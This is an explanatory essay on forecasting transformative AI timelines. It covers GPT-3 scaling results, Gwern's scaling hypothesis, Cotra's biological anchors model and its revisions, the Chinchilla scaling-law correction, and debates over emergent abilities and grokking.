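Brown and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest is usually called GPT-3. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days. At that compute, the law from January gives a loss of 1.76, and a formula from the GPT-3 paper gives 1.73. The two sets of models learned from different text, so these losses are only roughly comparable, but there was no sign that returns to more compute had collapsed.

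GPT-3 could also do tasks from a few examples. Developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of cases. With GPT-3, a user could instead put several solved cases in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, followed by an unsolved one. The model often solved it, although its parameters had not changed. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), this behaviour was mostly absent in GPT-2, and average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose faster with model size when the prompt contained examples.

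GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks but not on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, or SQuAD2, a reading comprehension test. It did barely better than guessing on ANLI, whose questions people had written to fool language models. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters hardly improved with size among the smaller models, then climbed quickly among the larger ones.

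### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay dated 28 May 2020 and extended over the following months, the writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case that these results were evidence about general intelligence. The strong form of Gwern's hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. Gwern attributed to DeepMind a weaker form, in which general AI would need large models and also several algorithms that researchers had yet to find.

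The argument for the strong form is based on how a model learns to predict text. The model first learns which letters are common, then words, then which words occur together, and these lessons greatly reduce its error. Later ones, such as keeping track of whether a character is alive, barely affect the average error because they matter in so few places. In Gwern's example sentence about Janelle and ice cream, understanding pronouns perfectly instead of guessing saves less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, the small gap that remains between a good model and a human predictor contains most of what people call reasoning, so a model that closed it would have to reason.

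Gwern had long found this argument impossible to refute but unconvincing. It shows what a model with a low enough loss must be able to do, but not that training will produce such a model. There might be too little text, or models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it had learned to pick up new tasks from examples, an ability nobody had designed into it. Before GPT-3, Gwern had also thought that curves from other large models were starting to bend and that scaling beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

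Gwern's essay overstated the drop in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern wrote that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter. Gwern projected a loss of 1.24 for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, a further fall of 28%. Nobody knew whether equal proportional falls would bring equally striking new abilities, but if they did, the next step would be about as impressive as the last one.

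### From the curve to a milestone

To predict a date from the compute law, a forecaster also needs to know the loss at which a model would reach the milestone and how quickly developers will add compute, neither of which Kaplan and colleagues measured.

Gwern supplied both in a footnote, calling the exercise irresponsible. Human scores on the relevant tests were scarce, but Gwern guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's, which put human level at 0.86. Reaching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, that would happen in 2027. If developers instead waited for the cost to fall to about $1 billion, with the price of a given performance halving every 16 months, it would happen in 2038. If compute grew fourfold a year, the estimate Kim and colleagues cited for pretraining, it would happen near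 the end of 2030.

These dates depend on a guess about human performance, and a small error in that guess greatly changes the estimate of compute. If human loss were 10% higher than Gwern assumed, the compute needed would fall about sevenfold. The calculation also extends the power law to about 8 billion petaflop/s-days, some 800,000 times the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to conflict. Predicting text as well as a person is also a different milestone from transformative AI.

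Lukas Finnveden forecast benchmark scores, which meant he didn't have to guess a human-level loss. For *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), he sorted GPT-3's benchmarks into 11 categories and plotted accuracy against loss for the eight models. He then extended the trends with straight lines and S-curves, and used the scaling laws to work out how much compute each loss would require. The categories improved at surprisingly similar rates. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Allowing for better software, possible data shortages and 5 to 10 years of falling hardware prices, he expected that cost to drop to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

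Finnveden thought that such a model could take over much customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance. He thought it would probably not automate most economic activity, because the benchmarks did not test long-term planning or original scientific ideas. Even perfect scores would therefore not settle when transformative AI would arrive. Because GPT-3 followed the trend set by smaller models, he thought it less likely that scaling alone would greatly surprise him, but also less likely that the trend would suddenly stop.

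### Forecasts in the summer of 2020

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) published one of the few clear before-and-after forecasts. He moved his 10% date for AGI from 2045 to 2035 and his median from 2050 to 2045, and left his 90% date at 2070. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He said the exact years came from gut feeling. In 2015 he had guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. By 2020 he put compute's share at 65%, which implied earlier dates because worldwide demand for hardware is a stronger force than growth in the number of researchers.

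Irpan had also expected a shortage of hand-labelled data to stall progress, because a model ten times as large seemed to need between 4 and 50 times as much data. GPT-3 weakened that objection because it had learned from largely unchecked web text. His other reasons had less to do with scaling: research tools improve, and several surprises in five years had taught him to widen his forecast. He had changed his dates before people began sharing demonstrations of GPT-3, which only prompted him to write about the change. In a follow-up, Irpan (2024) attributed most of his 2020 shift to the scaling hypothesis, which he thought deserved attention but had not been established.

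Irpan's post inspired a *Forecasting Thread* on the forum LessWrong that August, where people posted probability curves for human-level AGI. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* counts 14 forecasters. Their combined curve, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047, though each forecaster defined AGI somewhat differently. One forecaster, Ethan Perez, gave AGI from current methods a 25% chance by multiplying the chances that three stages of development would succeed (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2). His overall median was 2046. Another participant's forecast depended heavily on whether current methods would scale. If they did, this participant gave a 50% chance of AGI between 2028 and 2045. Without that assumption, the participant relied mainly on a rule of thumb that AI research, which began in 1956, had an even chance of continuing for as long as it already had, which gives a median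 of 64 more years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, gave one of the earlier forecasts in the *Forecasting Thread*, and another contributor suggested treating it as the earliest plausible date for AGI. In the November 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The other two participants, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, gave 13 and 40 years. All three had seen GPT-3 and the far better models that followed, so the evidence from scaling had not brought their forecasts into agreement.

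Some of the forum's forecasters thought that "lots of people have updated too much on GPT-3", as one put it, and that current methods still lacked key insights. Another was impressed by GPT-3 but expected that larger versions would be unable to plan for the long term, and therefore thought AGI before 2025 was very unlikely. The most pessimistic was a researcher who worked on very large language models. He accepted that intelligence depended on compute but argued that heat, the speed of light and the size of atoms would soon stop hardware from improving. He thought AGI was impossible on classical computers and would come from quantum computers around 2035 to 2037 or not at all.

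*Larger language models may disappoint you* challenged the scaling hypothesis more directly. It accepted that bigger models would be useful, but predicted that they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. It expected them to write text that sounded like abstract reasoning more often, but thought this would matter little. By contrast, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several researchers who met to discuss GPT-3 expected still larger models to learn more advanced skills from a few examples.

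### How far the evidence should have moved a forecast

The forecaster from the opening example gave 30% to the hypothesis that scaling suffices and 28.5% to transformative AI by 2035. Suppose they had thought the curve was 90% likely to hold as far as GPT-3 if scaling suffices, and 60% likely if it does not. When it held, their odds on the hypothesis would have risen by a factor of 1.5, raising its probability to 39% and their forecast to about 33%. A forecaster already convinced by Kaplan and colleagues in January might have given 95% and 85% instead, and their forecast would have risen only to about 30%.

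The factor is small because the curve could easily have held even if scaling would never produce transformative AI. Text prediction might improve smoothly for years while planning or scientific originality did not. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show which technologies are behind it.

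GPT-3's ability to learn from examples connected lower loss to something people cared about, so it justified a larger change in forecasts than the loss figure did, at least for those who had not expected it. It still gave no way to predict the next ability. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that learning from examples would appear when it did, or who could say what a further fall in loss would bring.

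### How the predictions fared

Models kept improving with size, as expected. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas were predicted to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 230,000 petaflop/s-days. The contradiction came from using too little data, and by the time of GPT-4 developers were using more data for each parameter.

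Finnveden's trends also held up well. OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on four of his benchmarks, and their average was close to his extrapolation. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions and worse on two tests of pronouns and reading. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found a fairly smooth S-curve linking compute to overall scores on two large benchmark collections, across 36 model sizes.

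Gwern was less accurate about institutions. In the 2020 essay, Gwern doubted that many organisations would change their research philosophies because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern noted that several organisations had built similar models and that Google and DeepMind were prioritising scale. Gwern then predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a later note, Gwern called this the 2022 essay's most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's popularity led the companies to release them. Errors like these matter for timelines because how soon models reach a given loss depends on how much companies spend.

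The same retrospective suggested that automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly. Two years later, in July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Gwern expected scale to make image models robust against inputs designed to fool them, but noted in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this.

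The doubters were right that AGI would not arrive before 2025. But models kept improving long after the hardware sceptic expected them to level off, and the forecast that language models would make little progress in abstract reasoning was wrong. Irpan, who had shortened his timeline, was too pessimistic about agents. He guessed that giving a text predictor goals and the ability to act would be much harder than it sounded, but language models now carry out long tasks as agents.

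It is less clear whether the sceptics were wrong about text prediction itself. Developers added reinforcement learning to pretraining, so the achievements of 2026 do not show that a much larger GPT-3 would have been enough. They are strong evidence that language models were not a dead end, but weaker evidence that only scale was missing.

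## The biological anchors forecast and the revised scaling law of 2022

Gwern and Finnveden started from GPT-3 and worked out how much further its trends had to continue. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a forecast that started from the human brain instead. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), called it a draft with many unsettled inputs, and its conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's official view. It still became the best-known timelines forecast of the early 2020s, under the name biological anchors. In 2022 DeepMind corrected one of the scaling laws behind it, so we can work out how many years such a correction shifts the forecast.

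### From the brain to a compute requirement

Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford the compute to train a transformative model, meaning a single system that would have a transformative effect once many copies were running. In the 2021 AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this effect as making economic growth about ten times faster.

The forecast combines two estimates: how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and how much compute developers could afford in each later year. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains both. Cotra based the first estimate on the brain because it is the only working example of general intelligence. The main version of her calculation has four steps.

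Ajeya Cotra began by estimating that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, although published estimates differ by several powers of ten.

She then estimated the size of the model. Engineers often do worse than nature, so she allowed an AI about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 operations per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. Assuming the same ratio of parameters to computation as in existing networks, such a model would have about 10^14 parameters, several hundred times as many as GPT-3.

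The third step was to estimate how much data the model would need. Relying largely on Kaplan and colleagues, Cotra assumed that a model with *N* parameters needs an amount of data proportional to *N*^0.8. Her median estimate was 22 trillion data points.

The last step was to estimate the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra couldn't measure the horizon length, so she considered three ranges: short (1 to 1,000 subjective seconds), medium (up to a million, or 12 days) and long (up to a billion, or 32 years).

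The compute requirement is the product of the operations per subjective second, the number of data points and the horizon length. With a horizon of nine hours, in the middle of the medium range, this gives

10^16 × 2.2 × 10^13 × 3.2 × 10^4 ≈ 7 × 10^33 operations.

Cotra's full calculation, which used a range of values at each step, centred on about 3 × 10^34 for medium horizons.

She also considered three other ways of counting. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Cotra thought this figure was far too low, partly because it implied that existing systems had a good chance of already being transformative, so she raised it. The evolution anchor is all the computation performed by nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a model that uses as much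 computation to run as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 |
| More than any anchor implies | 10% | – |

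GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so the medium-horizon figure is a hundred billion times as high.

### From compute to dates

In Cotra's forecast, three trends make the requirement affordable. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

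At 2020 prices, 3 × 10^34 operations would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. By 2045, cheaper hardware would have halved that cost ten times and better algorithms would have halved it ten more times, leaving about $290 billion. That is close to 1% of American GDP in the mid-2020s, so a medium-horizon model would become affordable around 2045.

The forecast dates are less spread out than the anchors, which are many powers of ten apart. While all three trends continue, affordable compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by only 2.6 years. Once spending has reached its limit, the delay is about four years.

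For each year, the model adds up the chances under each anchor, weighted as in the table, that developers can afford the required computation. If they could afford the equivalent of 10^33 operations, for example, they would almost certainly have enough under the lifetime anchor, have an even chance under the genome anchor and have almost no chance under the evolution anchor. The total is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, but does not reach 90% this century. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

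*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the results of Cotra's alternative settings. The median forecast for transformative AI was 2090 with conservative inputs and 2040 with aggressive ones, and the probability of it arriving by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%. Cotra considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

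David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticised its ecumenical approach of averaging very different estimates, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. If the estimates were independent measurements of one quantity, Bayes' rule would give the most weight to the most precise ones and produce a narrower range than any of them alone. Cotra instead treated them as rival hypotheses, so her average kept the whole spread from 10^28 to 10^41. That seems right for anchors that contradict one another, but the result then depends on weights she could only choose by judgement.

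### Chinchilla

In March 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann reported that developers with more compute should increase parameters and data at about the same rate. The team based this on more than 400 language models of various sizes, trained on various amounts of text. A developer with ten times the compute should make both about 3.2 times as large. The team concluded that Kaplan and colleagues had been wrong in 2020 to advise putting most of the extra compute into a larger model.

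The team reached this conclusion by three methods. One of them was to fit a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28.

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third for having too little data.

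DeepMind tested the result by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on almost five times as much text. The losses below come from the formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
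| Training operations | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for too few parameters | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for too little data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Having too little data added five times as much to Gopher's prediction error as having too few parameters, so the model was much larger than it should have been for the computation used to train it. Chinchilla scored about seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in dozens of subjects. It also needed less computation to produce each answer because it had fewer parameters.

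Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, gives one reason for the earlier mistake. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a network as its training run nears the end, but Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule for these adjustments that did not depend on the length of the run. The mistake was also hard to notice because the 2020 law favoured larger models over more text, so few people ran the experiments that would have shown the value of more text.

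Hoffmann's team had made a mistake too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. The published version fitted the points poorly, and its stated margins of error were far too narrow for a few hundred training runs. Their corrected formula is

loss = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2085 / *D*^0.366.

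With Gopher's compute, the original formula gave an optimal model size of about 40 billion parameters, while the team's other two methods gave about 70 billion. The corrected formula also gives about 70 billion, so the practical advice still holds. However, the error was in the formula, which is the part forecasters tend to use. For example, according to *Now this is forecasting*, the Chinchilla law is an important input to the Direct Approach, a later forecasting method from Epoch AI.

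### What the correction does to a date

Cotra fixes the number of parameters first and then calculates how much data they need. If a model grows from 10^11 parameters, roughly the size of GPT-3, to 10^14, its data must grow about 250-fold with her exponent of 0.8 and 1,000-fold with the revised exponent of 1. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the revision raises the compute requirement about fourfold. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute also grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the revision delays the forecast date by about a year.

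| Data exponent | Growth in data | Compute, relative to 0.8 | Delay at fourfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Cotra, 2020) | 250-fold | 1 | none |
| 0.95 (corrected formula) | 710-fold | 2.8 | 9 months |
| 1.0 (equal growth) | 1,000-fold | 4.0 | 12 months |
| 1.17 (original formula) | 3,300-fold | 13 | 22 months |

Growth is slower in Cotra's own model, so a fourfold increase takes a year and a half to make up, or two and a half years once spending has reached its limit. The median moves by less than this because the lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the data law.

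A reader of Cotra's 2022 update, discussed below, objected that finding a better way to train models could only bring the forecast date forward, not push it back, because developers could still use the old method. Another reader answered that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Chinchilla raises the estimated training compute if transformative AI requires a certain number of parameters, because those parameters need more data, but lowers it if transformative AI requires a certain loss.

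Under the original formula, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute by training a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, it would have taken about half. If compute grows fourfold each year, this lower requirement brings the forecast date forward by six months to a year, which roughly cancels the delay from the data exponent.

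Holding the loss fixed is the better choice for forecasters who care about what a system can do, because discovering a more efficient way to train can't increase the compute needed to reach the same performance.

Cotra's approach also assumes that the brain is about the right size for the data it receives. But a person can't read the whole internet, so evolution may have favoured a large brain that learns from little data. A smaller model trained on far more text might match the brain, in which case the size estimate should also be lower. Nardo adds that a forecaster who bases the forecast on the data a person receives, instead of on parameters, should move the expected date earlier in response to Chinchilla, because developers will increase data faster.

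Developers may also run out of training text sooner. Nardo calculated from an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text that developers who followed the Chinchilla scaling law would use it up by December 2023, instead of May 2025 on the earlier trend. At 20 tokens per parameter, a brain-sized model with 10^14 parameters would need about 600 times that stock. Repeating text helps only up to a point, so such a model would need other kinds of data or algorithms that need less data.

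Nardo was optimistic about such algorithms because people learn language from far less text than models do. Nardo argued that if a runner runs a good time with untied shoelaces, we should expect her to go faster once she ties them. One commenter replied that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, but research can stall for years because nobody has the right idea.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her dates earlier.

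| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Year when the probability reaches 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | 2050 | 2040 |
| Year when the probability reaches 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which multiplies the odds by about three. She presented this as a likelihood ratio that covered new arguments as well as new observations. She said the changes came largely from more thinking and from talking to people, and less from events in the world.

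Cotra's most important change was to the milestone. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because this would speed up the development of systems that could do the rest. For example, if researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, a tenfold speed-up would reduce that to one. A commenter objected that large experiments depend more on computing power than on labour, so replacing the researchers would not make the computers faster.

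The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that teaching it to do so would require long training episodes. She had seen little sign that this training was starting to take less compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn so efficiently. She therefore gave more weight to scaled-up language models with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor. At the growth rates in her original model, that difference alone would bring the date forward by about four years.

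Her other reasons carried less weight. Profits from AI would probably attract more investment in research than simple trend lines allowed for. Deep learning had not stalled in two years, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated by almost a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, an error worth about two and a half years. One reason favoured a later date: she was surprised that language models had so few profitable uses, though she wrote this nearly four months before ChatGPT came out.

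Chinchilla changed an explicit input to Cotra's model, but it was not one of her main reasons for revising her dates. A new idea of what the model should be forecasting mattered more.

Readers noticed that the new probabilities rose unevenly, by 10 points before 2026, 5 in the next four years and 20 in the six after that. They also questioned the sharp slowdown after 2040. Cotra replied that companies could not keep increasing spending so quickly once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. One reader agreed but said that uncertainty about when spending growth would slow should smooth the curve.

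### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, rejected the whole method. Scott Alexander described the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky argued that the brain and an AI use computation so differently that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much an AI will need. Similarly, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that was no reason to predict AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. The computation an AI needs depends on which algorithms researchers have, and the anchors don't include any information about those. He also expected a paradigm change too large to represent as a steady improvement in efficiency.

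Karnofsky replied that he used the anchors to set bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. Epoch AI similarly describes the forecast as a soft upper bound. Training one enormous model is a brute-force method, so if it would work by a certain year, researchers who find a cleverer method should succeed sooner. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it makes 2050 a poor choice for a median, since an upper bound should be later than the best guess.

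Another defence came from a commenter on the draft report, who argued that the framework assumes very little. Somebody who thinks data is the real constraint can enter a higher compute requirement. But this flexibility partly supports Yudkowsky's point, because the answer then comes from what the user believes about the requirement.

The anchors matter less than either side suggested, and less than the model's growth rates. At those rates, even a hundredfold error in the computing requirement moves the date by only about five years. The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to this point in arguing that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue. Nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had based that estimate mainly on one paper about image classifiers.

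### The parameter that was most wrong

Cotra's largest error was her estimate of algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander used a 2025 review by John Crox to compare the model's inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she had assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, and they improved about 3.0-fold. The compute used for training grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold a year. According to Alexander, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

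Cotra drew on a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly, as they could on a benchmark. Alexander explains the error by arguing that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching AlexNet was easy by 2020.

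By a rough calculation, effective compute has to grow about a hundred-billion-fold from the level of GPT-3 in 2020 to reach the centre of the medium-horizon anchor.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Year it reaches 3 × 10^34 |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's long-run trends) | 2048 |
| 3.1-fold (the same, with the AlexNet rate unadjusted) | 2042 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for what Cotra expected) | 2040 |
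| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 2031 |

The last figure is close to the 2030 that Crox got by entering Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. Cotra's adjustment to the AlexNet rate accounts for about six of the 17 years between the first row and the last. Most of the rest is because the AlexNet rate was itself too low.

Training compute may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate from the end of 2026 and algorithms kept improving as before, the last date in the table would be less than a year later.

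Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a new paradigm by now, but right that transformative AI would probably arrive before 2050. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would have decades to find something better. Alexander also credits the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who pointed out in 2022 that Cotra's model used single values for the rates of progress when it should have used ranges. The model gave early dates a probability of 10% or less, and using ranges would have raised it.

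None of this confirms the anchors, because nobody yet knows how much compute transformative AI requires. There is already evidence against the lowest anchor, 10^28 operations. At Epoch AI's growth rates, effective compute passed that level around the end of 2024 and is now near 10^30, but economic growth has not become ten times faster. At the same rates, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor, 10^32, in late 2028.

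Cotra has continued to move her dates earlier. She has since given a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, whereas her 2020 model gave about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. This roughly fivefold increase overstates how much her view changed, because the newer milestone is easier to reach and the 2020 model forecast when a transformative system would become affordable, which could be some years before anyone built one.

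## Emergent abilities and grokking: whether new abilities can be predicted from training loss

Cotra's anchors link compute directly to a transformative model. In practice, compute lowers a model's loss, and the lower loss must then lead to abilities. Developers can predict the loss well. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is much harder, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether this is because of the models themselves or how people score them.

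### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test scores against training compute for GPT-3, Chinchilla, PaLM and other models. On many tasks, scores stayed near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. GPT-3 models could hardly do simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

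People can easily mistake a lack of improvement with scale for a permanent limit, as an example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" shows. When asked to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text in one direction only. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. The largest PaLM model, which had the same one-directional design and was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, beat chance.

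If abilities do arrive like this, a model's failure at original research is poor evidence that its successor will fail too. The ability might come with the next model or only after a thousandfold increase in compute, and forecasters could not tell which from the scores so far.

### The scoring rule

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right with the same probability, and one mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-step accuracy raised to the 20th power.

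| Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step answer |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

As accuracy per step rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of correct final answers rises from about 1% to about a third. Marking only the final answer therefore makes steady improvement look like a jump. A small test makes the jump look sharper still, because a model that gets about one question in a hundred right will often score zero on a test with 50 questions.

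Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted how many changes it would take to correct each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

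Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and found that smaller models were already assigning higher probability to correct answers while their scores stayed flat.

### What survives the criticism

The criticism shows that a smooth quantity often underlies a jump. The jump still matters, because for many purposes the harsh scoring rule is the right one. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a company can't replace an engineer with a program that gets 80% of each job right. The date when a system becomes useful therefore depends on the harsh score, in the last column of the table.

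A forecaster can predict that column from per-step accuracy, but only with a good idea of what the steps are and how many there are. A 50% chance of completing 20 steps requires 96.6% accuracy per step, while the same chance of completing 200 steps requires 99.65%, an error rate about ten times lower. Nobody knows how many steps running a research programme takes. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects its own, so a model that checks its work can do much better than the table shows.

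*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) describes a further obstacle to predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. The score depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong answers, which the loss does not measure. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%. It answers correctly if the three wrong options have less than 30% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 35%.

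Some jumps also remain under scoring rules that give partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained language models of several sizes and found that models with the same loss scored about the same whatever their size, which supports using loss as the measure of progress. But on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved, even under these scoring rules. The loss curve did not show in advance where this threshold would be.

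Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict some abilities before they emerge. They trained small models further on examples of a task, which made the ability appear at a lower level of pretraining, and used the results to estimate how much pretraining the ability would need without the extra training. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much compute. If pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, the method gives roughly a year's notice, but only for abilities that someone has already thought to test.

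### Grokking

Grokking is a jump in ability that occurs within a single network during training, rather than between models of different sizes as in Wei's results. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in *Grokking* (2022), using small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96, with counting wrapping round like the hours on a clock. The network saw half of the 9,312 possible equations, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and had to fill in the rest.

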